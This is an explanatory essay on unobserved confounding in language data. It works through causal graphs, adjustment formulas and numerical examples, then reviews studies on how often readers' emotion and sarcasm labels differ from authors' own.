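# Unobserved Confounding in Language Data: Author's Meaning, Reader's Reading and the Label

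## What is unobserved confounding in text data?

In statistics, unobserved confounding occurs when two things vary together because a third, unrecorded thing influences both. It makes causes hard to infer from data collected without an experiment. A text begins with what its author meant to convey, which datasets rarely contain, and its label often comes from someone else who read it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) suggested in their survey of the field, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, that for this reason unobserved confounding is probably everywhere in language data.

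Suppose a customer writes a complaint to a company and either means to be polite or does not. A clerk reads the complaint, forms a view of it, and replies quickly or slowly. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) tested whether politeness brings a quicker reply, using real complaints from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards complaints about financial products to the companies concerned. They counted a complaint as handled quickly if the company took less than 15 days. Below, T is the customer's intention (1 for polite, 0 for not) and Y is the reply (1 for quick, 0 for slow).

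### Association and cause

Suppose polite complaints get quick replies more often than rude ones. Politeness and quick replies are then associated, so knowing T helps in guessing Y. The claim that politeness causes quick replies goes further. It means that the replies would have come at a different speed if the same customers had written more or less politely.

Polite messages can be associated with faster replies even if politeness doesn't cause them. A customer whose bank has charged a fee twice may be calm enough to write politely, and the clerk can refund the fee in a minute whatever the tone. A customer fighting a foreclosure may well be angrier, and the case takes weeks. The difficulty of the case affects both the politeness and the reply, so it is a confounder. If the dataset has no column for difficulty, the confounder is unobserved.

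Other possible confounders are harder to see. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, a study of the language models that now triage consumer complaints, Priest (2026) points out that politeness, vocabulary and grammar vary with age, education and socioeconomic status. An educated customer may also know which documents to attach, and that alone could speed the reply.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter, separate the two ideas by notation. P(Y = 1 | T = 1) is the share of quick replies among complaints that happened to be polite. P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) is the share there would be if every customer had written politely. The first quantity only requires filtering the records. The second refers to a changed world, in which something other than the customer's mood or circumstances has fixed the tone. Statisticians call T the treatment and Y the outcome,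 words borrowed from medicine, and the usual target is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where E means the average over all complaints.

Pryzant and colleagues picture the intervention as telling the writer to write politely or not, while keeping the topic and everything else the same. Priest approximated this with two language models, which were instructed to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles while preserving every fact. Three automated systems then chose a remedy. On held-out test complaints, the rate of winning money differed by at most half a percentage point between the styles of older and younger, richer and poorer, or more and less educated writers. But changing only the wording is hard, and two other models that checked a sample of the rewrites found material changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of them.

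### Causal graphs and back-door paths

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first may directly affect the second. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that the missing arrows are the strong assumptions, since each one rules out a direct effect. The complaint example has three arrows, T → Y, C → T and C → Y, where C is the difficulty of the case.

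Two paths connect politeness (T) with the reply (Y) in this graph. The first, T → Y, is the effect itself. The second, T ← C → Y, is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into T. It produces association between T and Y but carries no influence from one to the other. An experimenter who sets each complaint's tone by coin toss removes the arrow into T and so closes the path. Someone who has only records can block it by comparing complaints of equal difficulty. Under the back-door criterion, adjusting for a set of variables is enough if the set blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that T affects.

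The criterion implies that an analyst can sometimes estimate an effect without bias even when a common cause is unrecorded. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the case of a drug trial that failed to record patients' socioeconomic status, which affects both who takes the drug and how much patients weigh. If status affects recovery only through weight, adjusting for weight is sufficient. Similarly, if education speeds the reply only through the documents a customer attaches, an analyst with data on the attachments can adjust for those instead. Confounding remains when a hidden common cause has a path to the outcome that no recorded variable blocks. Analysts conventionally represent such a cause with a two-headed arrow, T ↔ Y.

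Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Suppose a company archives only complaints that were polite or got a quick reply. Every rude complaint in the archive got a quick reply, so rudeness will appear to speed up replies. Whether a complaint was archived is a collider, a variable that two others both affect, and looking only at archived complaints creates an association between rudeness and quick replies that was not there before.

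The graph that Pryzant and colleagues draw for complaints is longer than the one above because it separates the writer from the reader. The customer intends a level of politeness and also conveys other things that tend to correlate with it, such as topic and sentiment. All of these shape the text. The clerk then forms one reading of the politeness and another of the rest, and the two readings together determine the reply. So a back-door path runs from the intended politeness to the intended sentiment, through the text to the clerk's reading of that sentiment, and from there to the reply. Nobody has recorded the politeness or sentiment that the customer intended.

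### Adjustment in numbers

When the analyst has recorded C, and C satisfies the back-door criterion, the adjustment formula gives the effect from ordinary records:

ATE = Σ_c P(C = c) × { E[Y | T = 1, C = c] − E[Y | T = 0, C = c] }

We group the complaints by difficulty, find the gap between polite and impolite complaints within each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Our example uses 1,000 invented complaints, where every customer ticked a box to show whether they meant to be polite.

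| Complaints | Polite | Quick replies to polite | Not polite | Quick replies to not polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases (600) | 480 | 432 (90%) | 120 | 102 (85%) |
| Hard cases (400) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 320 | 112 (35%) |
| All (1,000) | 560 | 472 (84.3%) | 440 | 214 (48.6%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of almost 36 percentage points in favour of politeness. The gap is 5 points among simple cases and 15 among hard ones. The formula gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 points. Roughly three quarters of the raw gap arises because polite customers mostly had simple cases.

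Confounding can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 93% of men who took a drug recovered, against 87% of men who did not. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. Yet the drug looks harmful when the data for men and women are pooled. Adjusting for sex gives an estimated benefit of about 5 percentage points.

Without the column for difficulty, only the bottom row of the complaint table remains. That row is compatible with a positive effect of 9 points, no effect, or a negative effect, depending on how the missing column would have divided the complaints. A larger sample would estimate the 36 points more precisely but would not resolve this ambiguity. The tobacco industry once exploited a similar gap by proposing that some gene caused both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Data on only smoking and cancer could not show how much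 of the association came from such a gene.

### Three assumptions

The formula's assumptions are easiest to express with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the reply a complaint would get if its author wrote politely, and Y(0) the reply it would get otherwise. Only one of the two happens for each complaint. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

- **No unobserved confounding:** T ⊥ Y(t) | C, for t = 0 and 1. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among complaints of equal difficulty, whether the customer meant to be polite gives no clue to how fast the reply would have been under either tone.
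- **Overlap:** 0 < P(T = 1 | C = c) < 1 for every c. Each level of difficulty has some chance of a polite complaint and some chance of an impolite one. If everyone facing foreclosure wrote rudely, the records could not reveal how clerks treat polite letters about foreclosure.
- **Consistency:** if T = t, then Y = Y(t). The reply that came is the reply belonging to the tone the customer used. This fails if "polite" lumps together stiff formality and warmth, and clerks respond differently to the two. It also fails if one complaint affects another, as when a clerk moves a courteous letter to the front of the queue and the rest wait longer.

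Together they turn an average that nobody can observe into one that anybody with the records can compute:

E[Y(t)] = Σ_c P(C = c) E[Y(t) | C = c]
= Σ_c P(C = c) E[Y(t) | T = t, C = c]
= Σ_c P(C = c) E[Y | T = t, C = c]

The first line only averages over the groups. The second assumes that there is no unobserved confounding and that there is overlap, which ensures that the groups are not empty. The third assumes consistency. Randomising the treatment guarantees the first two assumptions but, as Feder and colleagues note, does not guarantee consistency. Without randomisation, no test on the data can confirm that there is no unobserved confounding, so analysts have to defend that assumption from what they know about the setting.

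With text, the first two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. An analyst worried about hidden confounders will want to adjust for as much of the complaint as possible. But *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) points out that the high dimension of text, which makes it so informative, also weakens overlap. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, describe an extreme case in which an instructor uses her university's past records to learn what kind of course description attracts more students. Almost no description occurs twice word for word, so she has almost no exact matches to compare. Two complaints with identical wording will look equally polite to the same clerk, so matching on the full text removes the variation in perceived politeness under study.

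### What the text is doing

In the complaint example, the text contains the treatment because the question is about the effect of how someone writes. Text can also be the outcome. Feder and colleagues imagine a forum that suspends abusive users for either a day or a week and wants to know which length of suspension makes their later posts less toxic.

A third use of text is to provide information about confounders when the treatment and outcome are something else. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, review this work and describe a study of how drinking affects academic success among more than 63,000 students on Twitter. The researchers had no demographic data, so they adjusted for the students' earlier posts, which stood in for facts about the students. In other studies, the language itself may be the confounder. For example, the topic of a scholarly article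 can influence both what gender readers take its author to be and how often other scholars cite it. Either way, the method can only recover what people wrote down, and *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) warns that text often lacks explicit information about key confounders. A customer's complaint, for instance, usually reveals what the dispute is about but is much less likely to reveal how long the customer stayed at school.

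In its last role, text is the input to a predictor, and the goal is not to estimate a causal effect. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that learns to predict diagnoses from the notes of several hospitals and then loses accuracy at new ones. The original hospitals differ both in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so the classifier learns to rely on formatting.

### Whose label is it?

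A predictor learns from labels, the values it is supposed to produce for each text, and it matters whether the author or a reader supplied them. A reviewer who gives a product five stars labels their own text, and a physician who writes up a diagnosis does much the same. An annotator who marks a stranger's message as rude, or a forum member who downvotes a post, records their reading of it.

Pryzant and colleagues used both sorts. For Amazon music reviews, they took the star rating as both the sentiment the reviewer intended and the sentiment a reader would perceive, reasoning that reviewers use the stars deliberately to convey it. For the complaints, they knew neither what the customers meant nor how the clerks took it, so they used a politeness score from a classifier trained on hand-labelled data. This score is a proxy, a measured stand-in for something unmeasured, and it reflects the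 judgments of labellers who were neither the customer nor the clerk.

### The claim by Feder and colleagues

Feder and colleagues discuss unobserved confounding in section 4.4 of their survey, as part of future work on robust and explainable prediction. They argue that nobody can expect to have a full causal model of text, so researchers will have to use partial models, which omit some of the causes and some of the relationships within the text. They write that confounding "between the variables that are explicitly specified in the causal model", for instance between a label and a recorded attribute such as the hospital, "is likely to be ubiquitous in language applications". They reason that authors write to express "a structured arrangement of semantic concepts", while the label answers a query about meaning, which may be the meaning the author intended or the one a reader took from the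 text.

The claim therefore covers labels from both authors and readers. The wording is the same in the version that Feder and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Neither version gives a proof, a measurement or a citation for the claim, and both leave the reader to work out how intentions and queries lead to hidden common causes. The claim is a considered judgement by thirteen researchers who know the area well, and they qualify it themselves with the word "likely".

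If they are right, someone estimating the effect of politeness may report the 36 points when the true effect is 9, and no column in the data would let them detect the mistake. Someone training a classifier on the same records may get a model that relies on a feature that only happens to correlate with the label, and that fails when the complaints come from a different company.

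## Why expect hidden common causes in most language data?

Feder and colleagues left out the steps from an author's intention to a hidden common cause. The reconstruction below fills them in and divides the argument into three cases, which the original does not. Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on who supplied the label and how that person came to read the text.

Six variables are enough to state it:

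- I, the intended meaning: everything the author meant to convey, including tone
- X, the text
- R, what a particular reader takes the text to mean
- Y, the label
- S, the context that author and reader share, such as membership of a forum or knowledge of yesterday's news
- B, the rest of the reader's background, such as politics or age

The shared context affects what the author means and how they word it (S → I, S → X), and the author's intention affects the text (I → X). The reader's reading depends on the text, the shared context and the reader's own background (X → R, S → R, B → R). The label comes either from the author (I → Y) or from the reader (R → Y). A typical dataset contains only the text (X) and the label (Y).

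### From intention to reading

S → R is the least obvious of these arrows. Most theories of communication hold that the text alone does not determine the reading, because readers use shared context to interpret the words rather than simply decoding them.

The philosopher Paul Grice separated what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains that, for Grice, what a speaker means depends entirely on what the speaker intends. If an oncoming driver flashes her headlights to tell you that yours are off, she intends you to believe it partly because you recognise that intention. Similarly, suppose a driver says he is low on petrol and his passenger replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver gathers that the station is open, though the passenger didn't say so, because the remark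 would otherwise be irrelevant. He can infer this because they share a goal and both know it.

A second tradition, the noisy-channel theory, starts from slips and mishearings. Someone who reads "The gift for the children are under the bed" may wonder whether the writer meant one gift and got the verb wrong, or meant several and dropped an "s". In *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, readers of such sentences weigh how likely each meaning was beforehand against how likely each slip is. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the rule as P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

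Rational-speech-act models combine this rule with Grice's idea of a cooperative speaker. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the basic version in three layers. With i for a possible meaning and x for an utterance, and with λ for how strictly the speaker picks the most useful words, the layers are:

P_literal(i | x) ∝ P(i) × [1 if x is true of i, otherwise 0]

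P_speaker(x | i) ∝ exp(λ × [log P_literal(i | x) − cost(x)])

P_listener(i | x) ∝ P(i) × P_speaker(x | i)

In their example, a speaker must use a single word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Take λ = 1 and equal costs. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "circle", which identifies it for certain, or "blue", which gives a literal listener a 50% chance of choosing correctly. So she says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally useful, and she says each half the time. A listener who hears "blue" and has no prior expectation about which object she means compares 1/2 with 1/3 and concludes that there is a 60% probability she means the blue square.

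Now suppose the listener already thought the blue circle was three times as likely a topic as the blue square. The comparison becomes 1 × 1/2 for the square against 3 × 1/3 for the circle, so the listener gives the circle a probability of 67%. The word and the rule of inference are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the expectation P(i), which in a real reader would come from S and B.

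These models have fitted people's behaviour well in simple games. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe experiments in which participants divided $100 between possible referents. The listener model's predictions, which used people's measured prior expectations, correlated strongly with the average bets. They add that the models capture what listeners assume about speakers, and that how rational speakers actually are is a separate question. The arrow from S to R depends only on what listeners assume.

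### When the author supplies the label

In the simplest case, the person who wrote the text also labels it, as when a reviewer gives stars. The writer's intention (I) then causes both the text (X) and the label (Y), X ← I → Y, and no arrow runs from X to Y. If an editor changed "superb" to "dreadful" after the reviewer had submitted the text and the stars, the stars would stay the same. The association between wording and rating comes entirely from their common cause.

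A star rating records only part of what a reviewer had in mind. It omits whether they also wanted to be funny, or to defend a band they have followed for years, and such aims may affect both the stars and the words. Sometimes a label does record nearly all of the writer's intention. Feder and colleagues treat a physician's diagnosis as a cause of the clinical note, and if the diagnosis were all that the physician meant to convey, Y would be a full record of I. Even then, context can affect both the label and the text. In the hospital example, the site is a common cause of diagnosis and wording even though the diagnosis is on record.

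A numerical example shows the practical consequence. Suppose people on two software forums post the message "Great, another update", and annoyed and pleased authors are equally likely to write it. In the first forum 80% of authors are annoyed, and in the second 20%. If q is the chance that an author in either mood writes the message, then in the first forum

P(annoyed | message) = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2q) = 0.8

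and in the second it is 0.2. Suppose each author also ticks a box to say whether they meant the message positively or negatively, while randomly chosen strangers, who see only the words, call it negative 70% of the time.

| Share of labels that are negative | First forum | Second forum |
|---|---|---|
| Author-supplied | 80% | 20% |
| Supplied by random strangers | 70% | 70% |

A classifier trained on the authors' labels in the first forum would label the message negative, which would be wrong four times out of five in the second forum. More data from the first forum would not help, because the message contains no information about its author's mood.

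### When a stranger supplies the label

The strangers' row stays the same because there is no confounding for the text as a whole. Random assignment makes the strangers' background B independent of the text, and they know nothing of either forum, so S can affect their reading only through the text. Only the path X → R → Y remains, so P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x).

The strangers are often wrong about the author's meaning. They agree with the author's own label 62% of the time in the first forum (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and only 38% in the second. Yet their labels are not confounded, while the authors' labels are, even though the authors know what they meant. A gap between intended and perceived meaning is therefore different from confounding. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) call figurative language, where the literal and intended meanings differ, "ubiquitous in human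 communication". That may well be true, but it doesn't show that confounding is ubiquitous too.

Researchers, however, usually ask about the effect of one property, such as politeness, or one word, rather than the effect of a whole text. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) point out in *The Confounder Trap* that reviews differ in sentiment, product category, specificity, writing quality and style all at once. They distinguish the effect of giving a document a different label, which may change its other attributes as well, from the effect of changing one perceived property while the others stay fixed. The author chose the property of interest (X₁) and the rest of the text (X₂) with one purpose in mind, so a back-door path runs X₁ ← I → X₂ → R → Y, no matter how carefully researchers assign the readers.

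Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works through a toy version. Every sentence has a subject (X₁), a verb phrase (X₂) and a description (X₃), as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". A small probabilistic grammar generates the sentences, and its first rule picks the food and the sentiment together:

| Food and sentiment | Probability | At α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
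| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 |

The number α, between −1 and 1, measures how far the reviewers favour pizza. Half of the sentences are about pizza whatever its value. If the words always match the choice made by the first rule, then

P(positive | pizza) = [(1 + α)/4] / (1/2) = (1 + α)/2

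which is 0.8 at α = 0.6. For sushi it is 0.2. Yet the label in this model depends only on the verb phrase and the description. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its sentiment alone, so P(positive | do(pizza)) and P(positive | do(sushi)) are both 0.5. The entire 60-point difference is confounding. The first rule plays the part of I: a reviewer who likes pizza settles the subject and the verdict in one go.

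Eisenstein expects correlations like this to fail elsewhere, because how often people say things varies more between settings than the meanings of their words do. On a site whose users prefer sushi, α might be −0.6, and "pizza" would predict a negative review with the same 80% confidence.

This confounding is milder than the kind in author-supplied labels. The writer's intention is unrecorded, but it affects the label only through words that the analyst has. Comparing sentences with the same verb phrase and description removes this confounding, and the difference between pizza and sushi disappears. In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) argue on the same grounds that adjusting for all the other words is enough to estimate how the word "love" affects the sentiment of film reviews. Reviews containing "love" were 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, and the adjusted estimate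 was 2.9. They also doubt that intent is the only reason words occur together, since each word in a sentence constrains the next, but adjusting for the other words would deal with that too.

The argument is sound when strangers assign the labels. It fits their own data, a collection of film reviews, less well, because those labels come from the reviewers' own ratings. A reviewer's intent therefore affects the label directly as well as through the text.

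Even with labels from strangers, adjusting for the rest of the text can fail. At α = 1 nobody praises sushi or criticises pizza, so there are no matching sentences to compare. It can also be unclear which parts of the text to adjust for. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data*, discuss how including a theorem affects whether a conference accepts a paper. Many of the submission's other words, such as a discussion of what the theorem implies, are there only because of the theorem, so adjusting for them would remove part of its effect. For politeness, they suggest treating formality and sentiment as components of politeness itself, and adjusting for things like topic and brevity.

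Zhang and Zhang also worry about measurement. The number of equations in a text is easy to count, but features such as tone or the trustworthiness of a claim have to be estimated by a model that makes mistakes. They think unmeasured confounding is an even greater concern with text than elsewhere because the relevant features may lie "buried under the ocean of words". If so, an analysis can omit a confounder that is present in every document.

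Readers' hidden traits can also confound the effect of a perception. A reader's politics may influence both whether they find a post rude and whether they report it, and then B is a common cause of the reading and the report. Neubrander and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the words alone determine what a reader perceives. Feder and colleagues warn that even after randomising which texts people read, an analyst must assume that readers' hidden traits, such as political ideology, cause no confounding. Their warning applies to the effect of a perception, but it seems too cautious for the effect of the text itself, since random assignment makes those traits independent of the text.

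### When the reader shares the author's situation

Many labels come from people who know the author. Forum members vote on each other's posts, and colleagues answer each other's emails. In these cases, S affects the text through what the author means and how they say it, and it also affects the reading directly. The path X ← S → R → Y therefore confounds the relationship between the whole text and its label, as well as the relationship between each property of the text and the label.

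If the readers in the "Great, another update" example belong to the same forum as the author, they know how annoyed its members tend to be. Both moods are equally likely to produce the message, so by Bayes' rule reading it doesn't change a reader's prior belief, which is an 80% chance of annoyance in the first forum and 20% in the second. If each reader picks the more likely interpretation, 100% of the labels are negative in the first forum and 0% in the second. Adjusting for the message's words can't account for this difference, because the words are the same in both forums.

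*Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* (Kao and Goodman, 2015) shows how strongly shared context can affect a reading. Kao and Goodman showed 59 people pictures of the weather and told them that a woman and her friend were looking at this view through a window. The woman then remarked on the weather, using an adjective that the experimenters picked at random. On a scale from 0 (definitely not ironic) to 1 (definitely ironic), "The weather is terrible" averaged 0.90 with one of the sunny pictures and 0.15 with one of the bad-weather pictures. Because the adjective was random, the experiment tested only the arrow from S to R. In ordinary conversation the weather also influences what people say about it, which makes it a confounder.

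A confounder would do less harm if the text stated it, but people tend to omit what their readers already know. One of Grice's maxims of conversation is to say no more than the exchange requires. In repeated reference games, where one person describes the same unfamiliar shapes to a partner again and again, descriptions can shrink to a single word. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) recounts a 1964 study in which a speaker might start by comparing a shape to a martini glass turned upside down in a wire stand, and end by calling it "martini". The shortening depends on signs that the partner has understood, so practice alone doesn't easily explain it. *From partners to populations* (2021) adds that people who overhear the final messages but missed the start often can't understand them.

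This suggests that the text may be least informative about S where author and reader share the most, though the experiments did not test this. If an update wiped everyone's files last night, forum members are unlikely to explain this before complaining. Their archived posts and votes would include the sarcastic complaints and the reactions to them, but perhaps not the event that caused both.

The complaints to financial companies can also have a hidden common cause. A clerk who opens a complaint may have the customer's account on the same screen, so the difficulty of the case can affect both the tone of the complaint and the reply, even if the customer only alludes to it with "as you know".

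A related problem arises when readers choose what to read. Suppose hostile users mostly open posts with provocative titles, while friendly users open anything. Posts with provocative titles will then have a larger share of hostile readers, who downvote more whatever the post says. Strictly, this is selection on a collider, because the title and the reader's temperament both influence whether the reader opens the post. It needs no common cause, but the resulting association between provocative titles and downvotes misleads an analyst in much the same way.

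### Is confounding really ubiquitous?

The best objection to this argument is that texts record more than it implies. Several methods depend on this. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* assumes that some subset of the words contains all the confounding information, so that adjusting for this subset is enough. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) studies the effect of training on workers' earnings, where ability affects both who gets trained and what they earn. It argues that ability leaves a "digital footprint" in workers' profile descriptions, and that adjusting for the profile therefore blocks the confounding.

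Adjusting for workers' written profiles removes confounding by ability only if the profiles reveal everything relevant about ability. Suppose half of all workers are able. Able workers earn $10,000 more, and 80% of them take a training course, compared with 20% of the others. Even if the training has no effect on earnings, trained workers will earn $6,000 more on average than untrained ones. If profiles reveal ability correctly 80% of the time, comparing workers with similar profiles reduces this false effect only to about $4,400, leaving nearly three quarters of the bias. How much a given text reveals about its author's circumstances is an empirical question, and assuming that it reveals enough is no safer than assuming that it doesn't.

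Blind annotation is a stronger reply because it changes the causal structure. Having randomly assigned strangers label the texts cuts the path through S, which removes confounding with the text as a whole. But it also changes the label. A stranger's reading of "martini" is a poor guide to what the partner understood, and a stranger's view of a complaint is not the clerk's. A researcher studying how forum members react to one another can't replace them with outsiders. It also matters how often outsiders miss the author's meaning, which researchers have measured directly.

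LePore and Stone (2015) question Grice's theory of communication, arguing that linguistic rules govern most or perhaps all of what he attributed to inference about speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions their view as part of an ongoing debate. If they are right, the arrow from S to R may be weaker than Grice's followers suppose, but it would be hard to remove altogether, given how differently people took the same remark about the weather. The other cases don't depend on that arrow. A reviewer's intention would still cause both the stars and the words, and a love of pizza would still lead someone both to write about pizza and to praise it.

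Individual words nearly always predict labels, but that doesn't mean confounding is everywhere. Eisenstein extends the toy grammar with negation, so that a positive reviewer can write either "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing". For no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment on its own, α must be exactly 0, and exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must use negation. Real language will almost never be so balanced. Only some of the resulting correlations come from confounding, as the one between pizza and praise does. "Delicious" predicts a positive label largely because of what it means, and a model should use it.

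"Ubiquitous" is therefore too strong for whole texts that strangers have labelled blind, as in many annotation projects. It is about right for the separate properties of a text, under any labelling scheme, because authors choose those properties together, though the analyst at least has the words to adjust for. The claim is most worrying for author-supplied labels and for reactions from people who know the author's situation, because the common cause can affect these without passing through the text. None of this establishes how large the bias is, since a causal graph has the same arrows whether the common cause shifts a label by half a percentage point or by sixty.

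## How often do readers miss what the author meant?

Researchers can measure how far readers' interpretations differ from what authors meant only when the author and at least one other person have labelled the same text. Such datasets are scarce, since strangers are cheaper to recruit than authors, and most of them concern emotion or sarcasm. They show large gaps between authors' and readers' labels. Readers who try to pick an author's emotion from a long list usually fail to match the author's own answer, and in one sarcasm dataset a panel of readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets. These gaps are a problem for anyone who uses a reader's label in place of the author's meaning, as some methods for estimating the effect of wording do. Fewer studies address the separate question of whether the gaps amount to confounding.

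### Authors against strangers

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recruited 123 American social media users, who uploaded screenshots of 729 of their own posts. For each post, its author ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then tried to identify the author's emotions from the same screenshot.

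Li and colleagues report two kinds of score. Precision (P) is the share of a reader's labels that match the author's, and recall (R) is the share of the author's labels that the reader found. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often two people agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

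Agreement between the authors and the majority of readers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Averaged over the emotions, F1 was 0.32 for readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race, 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these, and 0.40 for the models. The models and the similar readers had the same precision, 0.38, but the models had higher recall, finding half of the authors' labels while the similar readers found 29%. Models newer than these, which date from 2023 and 2024, may do better, but some posts contain few clues to what the author meant. For example, one author introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley, and had meant to express love, excitement and optimism.

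Readers find it hard to pick the author's exact emotion from a long list. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) used messages from Vent, a social network whose users tag each message with their own emotion. Five readers saw each of 2,640 messages, 30 for each of 88 emotions. They chose the author's exact emotion 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing, and the right one of nine broader categories 34% of the time. Some of the misses may come from how the writers tagged their messages, since people choosing among so many tags sometimes choose arbitrarily.

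For *WRIME* (2021), Kajiwara, Chu and colleagues hired 50 Japanese writers to rate 17,000 of their own posts for the intensity of eight emotions, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong), and three readers to rate the same posts. When a writer reported strong anger, readers saw no anger 59% of the time. For strong trust, the figure was 82%. But when the writer reported no anger, readers agreed 98.6% of the time. One writer posted about finding a flat tyre and hearing that it might be mischief. The writer reported strong anger, but two of the three readers detected none and the third only a little.

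Customer-service chats are the setting closest to the complaints in earlier examples. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people play customers of airlines, online shops and similar firms. The participants thought they were chatting with a machine, but a human operator was steering the conversation towards a good or bad ending. Afterwards the participants labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same 838 messages. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance much as kappa does, averaged 0.21 between outsiders and participants and was 0.61 among the outsiders.

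### Did both sides answer the same question?

These gaps arise partly because authors and readers answered different questions. Labat and colleagues asked participants what they had felt, and a customer can feel furious while writing a civil message. Kajiwara and colleagues' readers rated the emotion they received from a post, which may differ from the emotion they would have guessed its writer felt.

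Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 authors in the UK and Ireland, who reported both the emotion they had felt during an event and the one they had expressed in a post about it. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about 10% of the posts. Three readers each then tried to reconstruct the author's answers for 1,440 posts. Even for the expressed emotion, with only six to choose from, a reader's F1 against the author was 0.47. It was about 0.25 lower where the felt and expressed emotions differed. So the mismatch between feeling and expression makes reading harder, but it is too rare to explain most of the disagreement between readers and authors.

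Readers did even worse at working out how the author saw the event. Each author had rated the event from 1 to 5 on 21 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how responsible they were for it. Overall, the readers' guesses were about as accurate as giving every post the average score.

Two well-known emotion datasets distinguish the emotion a text expresses from the emotion it evokes, but all their labels come from readers, not from the texts' authors. For *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017), crowd workers rated the emotion that a text's author expressed and, separately, the emotion it would evoke in an average reader. For *GoodNewsEveryone* (Bostan, Kim and Klinger, 2019), annotators named the emotion that each of 5,000 news headlines expressed and the one they felt on reading it. Bostan, Kim and Klinger point out that a headline about a happy Novak Djokovic expresses joy but may not please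 a supporter of Roger Federer. Such differences matter for predicting reactions, but they don't measure how often readers misunderstood the writer.

### Are the misreadings random?

If readers' mistakes were independent, two readers would agree with each other less than either agrees with the author, because both would make mistakes. Suppose half of all messages are angry and each reader judges 80% of the messages correctly. A reader then agrees with the author 80% of the time, a kappa of 0.6. Two readers agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), a kappa of 0.36.

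Three of the emotion studies found the opposite order:

| Texts | Measure | Reader and author | Two or more readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 posts with images | F1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 17,000 Japanese posts | Weighted kappa (near misses count in part) | 0.44–0.47 | 0.55–0.59 |
| 838 customer-service messages | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.61 |

Each row uses a different measure, so figures can only be compared within a row. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research on speech, where observers agree with one another more than they agree with the speaker.

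One explanation is that readers share misreadings because they all respond to the same words. Another is that authors label less consistently than readers do, for instance because each has their own idea of what counts as strong anger. Both probably contribute. Labat and colleagues' figures support the first explanation, at least for gratitude. The outsiders agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it (a kappa of 0.96), presumably because customers typed "thank you". But of the messages that an outsider or the participant marked as grateful, both marked only 28%, and the outsider alone marked 56%. People often thank someone just to be polite. Anyone who checked the labels only by comparing annotators with each other would have judged gratitude the most reliable category.

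Shared misreadings also limit how much adding readers helps. Bagdon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three readers had an F1 of 0.48 against the author, compared with 0.47 for a single reader. Averaging helped somewhat more with the Japanese posts, raising agreement with the writer to 0.52, so some of the error there was noise from individual readers.

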